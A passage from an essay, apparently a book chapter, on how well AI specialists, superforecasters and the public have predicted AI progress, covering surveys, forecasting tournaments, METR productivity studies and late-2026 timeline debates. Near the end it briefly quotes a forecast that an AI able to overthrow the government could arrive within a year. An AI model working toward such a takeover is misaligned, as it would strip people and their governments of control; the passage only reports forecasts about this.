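The last of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is an expert's past record, which can be used to test the expertise claim. If people need technical understanding to judge where AI is going, those who work on AI should have predicted it better than those who don't. Nobody can score a forecast of an intelligence explosion yet, but many people have put dates or probabilities on smaller developments in AI.

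### The old dates

Good predicted 1978 and then the end of the twentieth century, and was wrong both times. Other specialists did no better. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. That same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, argued that the field was about to stall because programs that followed explicit rules lacked most of what people use to make sense of a situation. Dreyfus was much closer to the truth for the next twenty years. He was less accurate about chess programs, which he had mocked, and he lost a game to one in 1967.

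Vinge's predicted range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended. The undated predictions in his 1993 essay have held up well. He thought that people vastly underestimated the Internet, and that machines as capable as humans would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because the software would take many false starts. Moravec's forecast that computers would match the brain's power between about 2002 and 2032 also did well. He put the brain's power at roughly 100 trillion operations a second, and the largest supercomputers reached that speed before 2010. Forecasters who extended a hardware trend therefore did much better than those who predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

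Yudkowsky's date of 2005 was a target, not quite a prediction, though missing it suggests that he misjudged how hard the work was. His forecast of a five-year project is harder to judge because it assumed as much computing power as a human brain and the staff of a Manhattan Project. Computers that powerful have existed for years, but nobody gave him the staff, so the forecast never strictly failed. The companies that assembled large teams and powerful computers trained neural networks instead of writing a seed AI, so their progress doesn't test the forecast either.

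Well-known predicted dates for AI are a biased sample, because people like to repeat the embarrassing ones. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this bias by using a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no evidence that they do.

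Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts' dates looked like everyone else's, which would weaken the expertise claim. But in 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. They had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached a prediction as a list of who was an expert. The collection still shows that forecasters like dates a comfortable distance ahead, but its comparison of experts with outsiders is worthless.

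### What AI researchers say when asked

Grace and her colleagues later surveyed researchers. In 2016, 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences replied, and in 2023, 2,778 from six conferences and journals did. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two groups' dates should be about the same.

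The answers to the two questions were decades apart. In 2016 the researchers as a group gave even odds of the first happening by 2061 and the second by 2138. By 2023 those dates had moved to 2047 and 2116. Changing the wording therefore shifted the answer by about 70 years, at least three times as much as seven years of rapid progress in AI did. Researchers also gave later dates when asked how likely something was by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability. People with a settled, well-founded view of when something will happen don't give answers that depend this much on how the question is asked.

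Some respondents to the 2016 survey also judged a version of Good's argument: if machines did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought this argument likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely. So most people who understood the technology did not accept Yudkowsky's conclusion. But they may have considered the argument for only a minute, and a survey can't show whether they had thought about feedback and diminishing returns.

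### A tournament with scores

Surveys collect opinions, but a tournament can show who was right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding records in earlier contests, mostly about world politics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores on the first 38 of 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests, and this is how likely each group had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

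| AI's achievement | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists did so by less. On each of the four questions, they gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If this was a single surprise, the evidence for the specialists is weak, closer to 3 to 1.

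The specialists' lead on AI looks even less impressive beside the climate questions, where they were less accurate than the superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate about AI, where progress was fast. Their knowledge of the technology could explain this pattern, but so could the optimism of people who choose to work on it. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

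Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, which suggests that some people forecast better than others. But individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though even this didn't beat extending the trend, which an outsider could have done without specialist knowledge.

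### A panel that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of four kinds of expert (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), as well as superforecasters and the public. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic difference between the forecasts of the four expert groups. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that a programmer and an economist would inevitably disagree about superintelligence, although the panel answers more ordinary questions.

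Specialists and outsiders have also been wrong together. One early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts put the chance at 60% by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, just under a year after the survey closed, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

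METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length means the time a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two. The experts had given even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters had given even odds of reaching it by 2028, although in 2022 they had been more cautious about AI than the experts.

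In the same survey, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI was defined as a commercial system that could outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' forecast reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts also gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans did, which was the highest level on their scale and the closest the panel came to forecasting the Singularity.

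The wording of questions has also caused problems. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed that the report treated the answers to one question as direct probabilities, when the question had asked panellists to predict what the panel would later judge. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the newest published survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't meet the question's definition because the company had already released the models.

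Specialists in forecasting have been wrong about AI's progress in their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. Tyler Cowen, the economist who wrote with Hanson about honest disagreement, said one or two years. By July 2026, the best AI systems were about level with superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people who simply extrapolated trends had long expected this in 2026 or 2027.

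Not everyone accepts that AI has matched professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus were still ahead of any individual AI system in May, and cautions against claims of parity based on questions whose answers were already known. Even so, Cowen's estimate looks much better than Silver's.

### Programmers judging their own speed

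Experienced programmers have misjudged how much AI helps with their own work, even though specialists have a better chance of being right about something so familiar. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real jobs, about two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each job, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 24% and still believed afterwards that they had cut it by 20%.

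Outside experts did even worse, although METR paid them more for better guesses. Economists predicted that the tools would cut working time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. This is about as direct a test of Yudkowsky's view against Hanson's as anyone has run, though on a much smaller question. The machine-learning experts surely knew far more about how the tools worked, but they did about as badly as the economists. The programmers, who knew the particular projects, were somewhat closer, but even after doing the work they thought the tools had sped them up, when they had been slowed down.

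Because the study included only sixteen programmers, the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) thought it much safer to conclude that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than that AI slows programmers down. This caution was wise, because a second experiment did not find the same slowdown. METR (2026) began that experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. AI cut the time tasks took by about 18% for those ten and about 4% for the newcomers, although neither result excludes a small slowdown.

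METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part left out some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. The tasks AI helped with most were therefore the most likely to be missing.

That leaves people's own estimates, which the first experiment had shown to be unreliable. Early in 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, half of them regular users of Anthropic's Claude Code. The median worker claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. Their estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question, presumably because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. They also recalled that AI had made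 their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period when the first experiment was measuring a slowdown. The survey covered different people and a different question, so it doesn't contradict the experiment, but it gives no extra reason to trust people's estimates.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first experiment, which may have made them more accurate or just more modest. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public examples of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

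Better measurements are beginning to replace such impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published on 30 November 2026, gave participants eight hours to make a model-training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The study measured this difference instead of relying on guesses, but it compared one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

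Access to confidential evidence helps, but estimating how much AI speeds up a whole company still takes a good deal of guesswork. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR carried out an assessment inside Anthropic in the autumn. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help accounted for most of the difference. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

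Insiders may also be slow to notice how far AI has advanced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Informed people in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has no professional background in AI research but has spent years interviewing AI researchers, so he is a fair example of the interactional expertise that Collins describes. Early in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He now expected AI to match the best experts in every field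 by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In about three years, AI had gone from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions, as opposed to proving things. Patel answered that this matters much less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and don't need a new theory of why. His answer is reasonable for research that can be tested quickly, but it is weaker if the most useful experiments are slow and expensive, because the AI systems used in mathematics could check their guesses almost for free.

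One sceptical reader asked whether Patel had "a real job" that involved using AI every day, because the reader did and saw nothing like what Patel described. This sceptic, too, was appealing to expertise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he did use AI daily, and had himself argued for a year and a half that its inability to learn on the job made it less productive. METR's first experiment makes it hard to know how much weight either side's daily use deserves.

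Ege Erdil has the technical background and is much less convinced. He worked at Epoch AI, co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that on 27 November Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He doubted that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of computers and data. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave a probability between theirs but over a shorter period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast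 With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year.

Erdil has changed his view too. In 2025, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and his co-founder expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible, so a probability of 20% is a large change. Even as the sceptic in November's debate, he gave a date of 2040, about ten years earlier than the median from the institute's experts in the spring, although the definitions differ.

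Colleagues with the same data have disagreed just as widely. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a discussion at Epoch AI about when American economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Erdil's median was 2055 to 2060, and Matthew Barnett's was 2035 to 2040. Erdil stressed that AI was still bad at routine physical tasks and common sense, abilities that had been evolving for far longer than mathematical ability. The two had similar training and worked in the same place, so a difference in specialty does not easily explain their disagreement.

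Waiting until 2029 will not settle much between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Suppose Erdil gives the explosion a 20% chance of happening by then and Kokotajlo gives it 50%. If it happens, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Erdil by only 1.6 to 1, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%. A reader who trusts them equally today should then be 62% confident in Erdil's view. Telling such forecasters apart requires many predictions that can be checked sooner, such as Erdil's that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

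### From benchmarks to explosions

Even a long record on such questions might not help much with predicting the Singularity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's short-term accuracy in its 2022 tournament with their views on long-term risks, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero. Good short-term forecasters didn't tend toward any particular view of the long term, so an outsider can't simply adopt the opinion of the best ones.

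Skill at forecasting AI benchmarks may also not carry over to predicting an intelligence explosion. Extending the trend has been the most accurate method so far, but an intelligence explosion would be a departure from the trend. Somebody who uses this method could be right about every benchmark for ten years and still miss the explosion. A forecaster who predicts a departure every year will be wrong until it happens. Before then, the first forecaster can have the better record, but that doesn't show which of them understands the mechanism behind an explosion.

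Short-term results bear on parts of the argument. People who thought AI was decades from doing original mathematics were wrong about something that matters to whether it can do research. But a takeoff also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much computing power experiments need, and no benchmark score measures either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey designed to collect forecasts about AI speeding up its own development, so a relevant record may yet accumulate. More of the 2022 questions resolve in 2030, the last year of Vinge's range. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the specialists gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

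These comparisons all depend on who counts as a specialist, since people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join the field and to answer a long questionnaire about it. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as a major danger. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey of technical workers replied. This selection could make specialists look unusually wise if AI progresses quickly over a decade, or too excited about AI if progress is slow.

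Financial interests also make forecasts harder to assess, though people don't always predict what would benefit them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that others have overstated how soon superforecasters expect AI to beat them. It may be right, but it has a financial interest in that conclusion. Patel has invested in Mechanize, yet for most of 2025 and 2026 he told his audience that current AI was less useful than it looked. Erdil had staked a company on automating all work while holding that this was decades away. The heads of the leading AI companies have much more at stake than either, and the panel's experts expect much slower progress than those executives do. However, the panel's industry members forecast about the same as its economists and policy researchers, so working in the industry doesn't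 by itself seem to change forecasts much.
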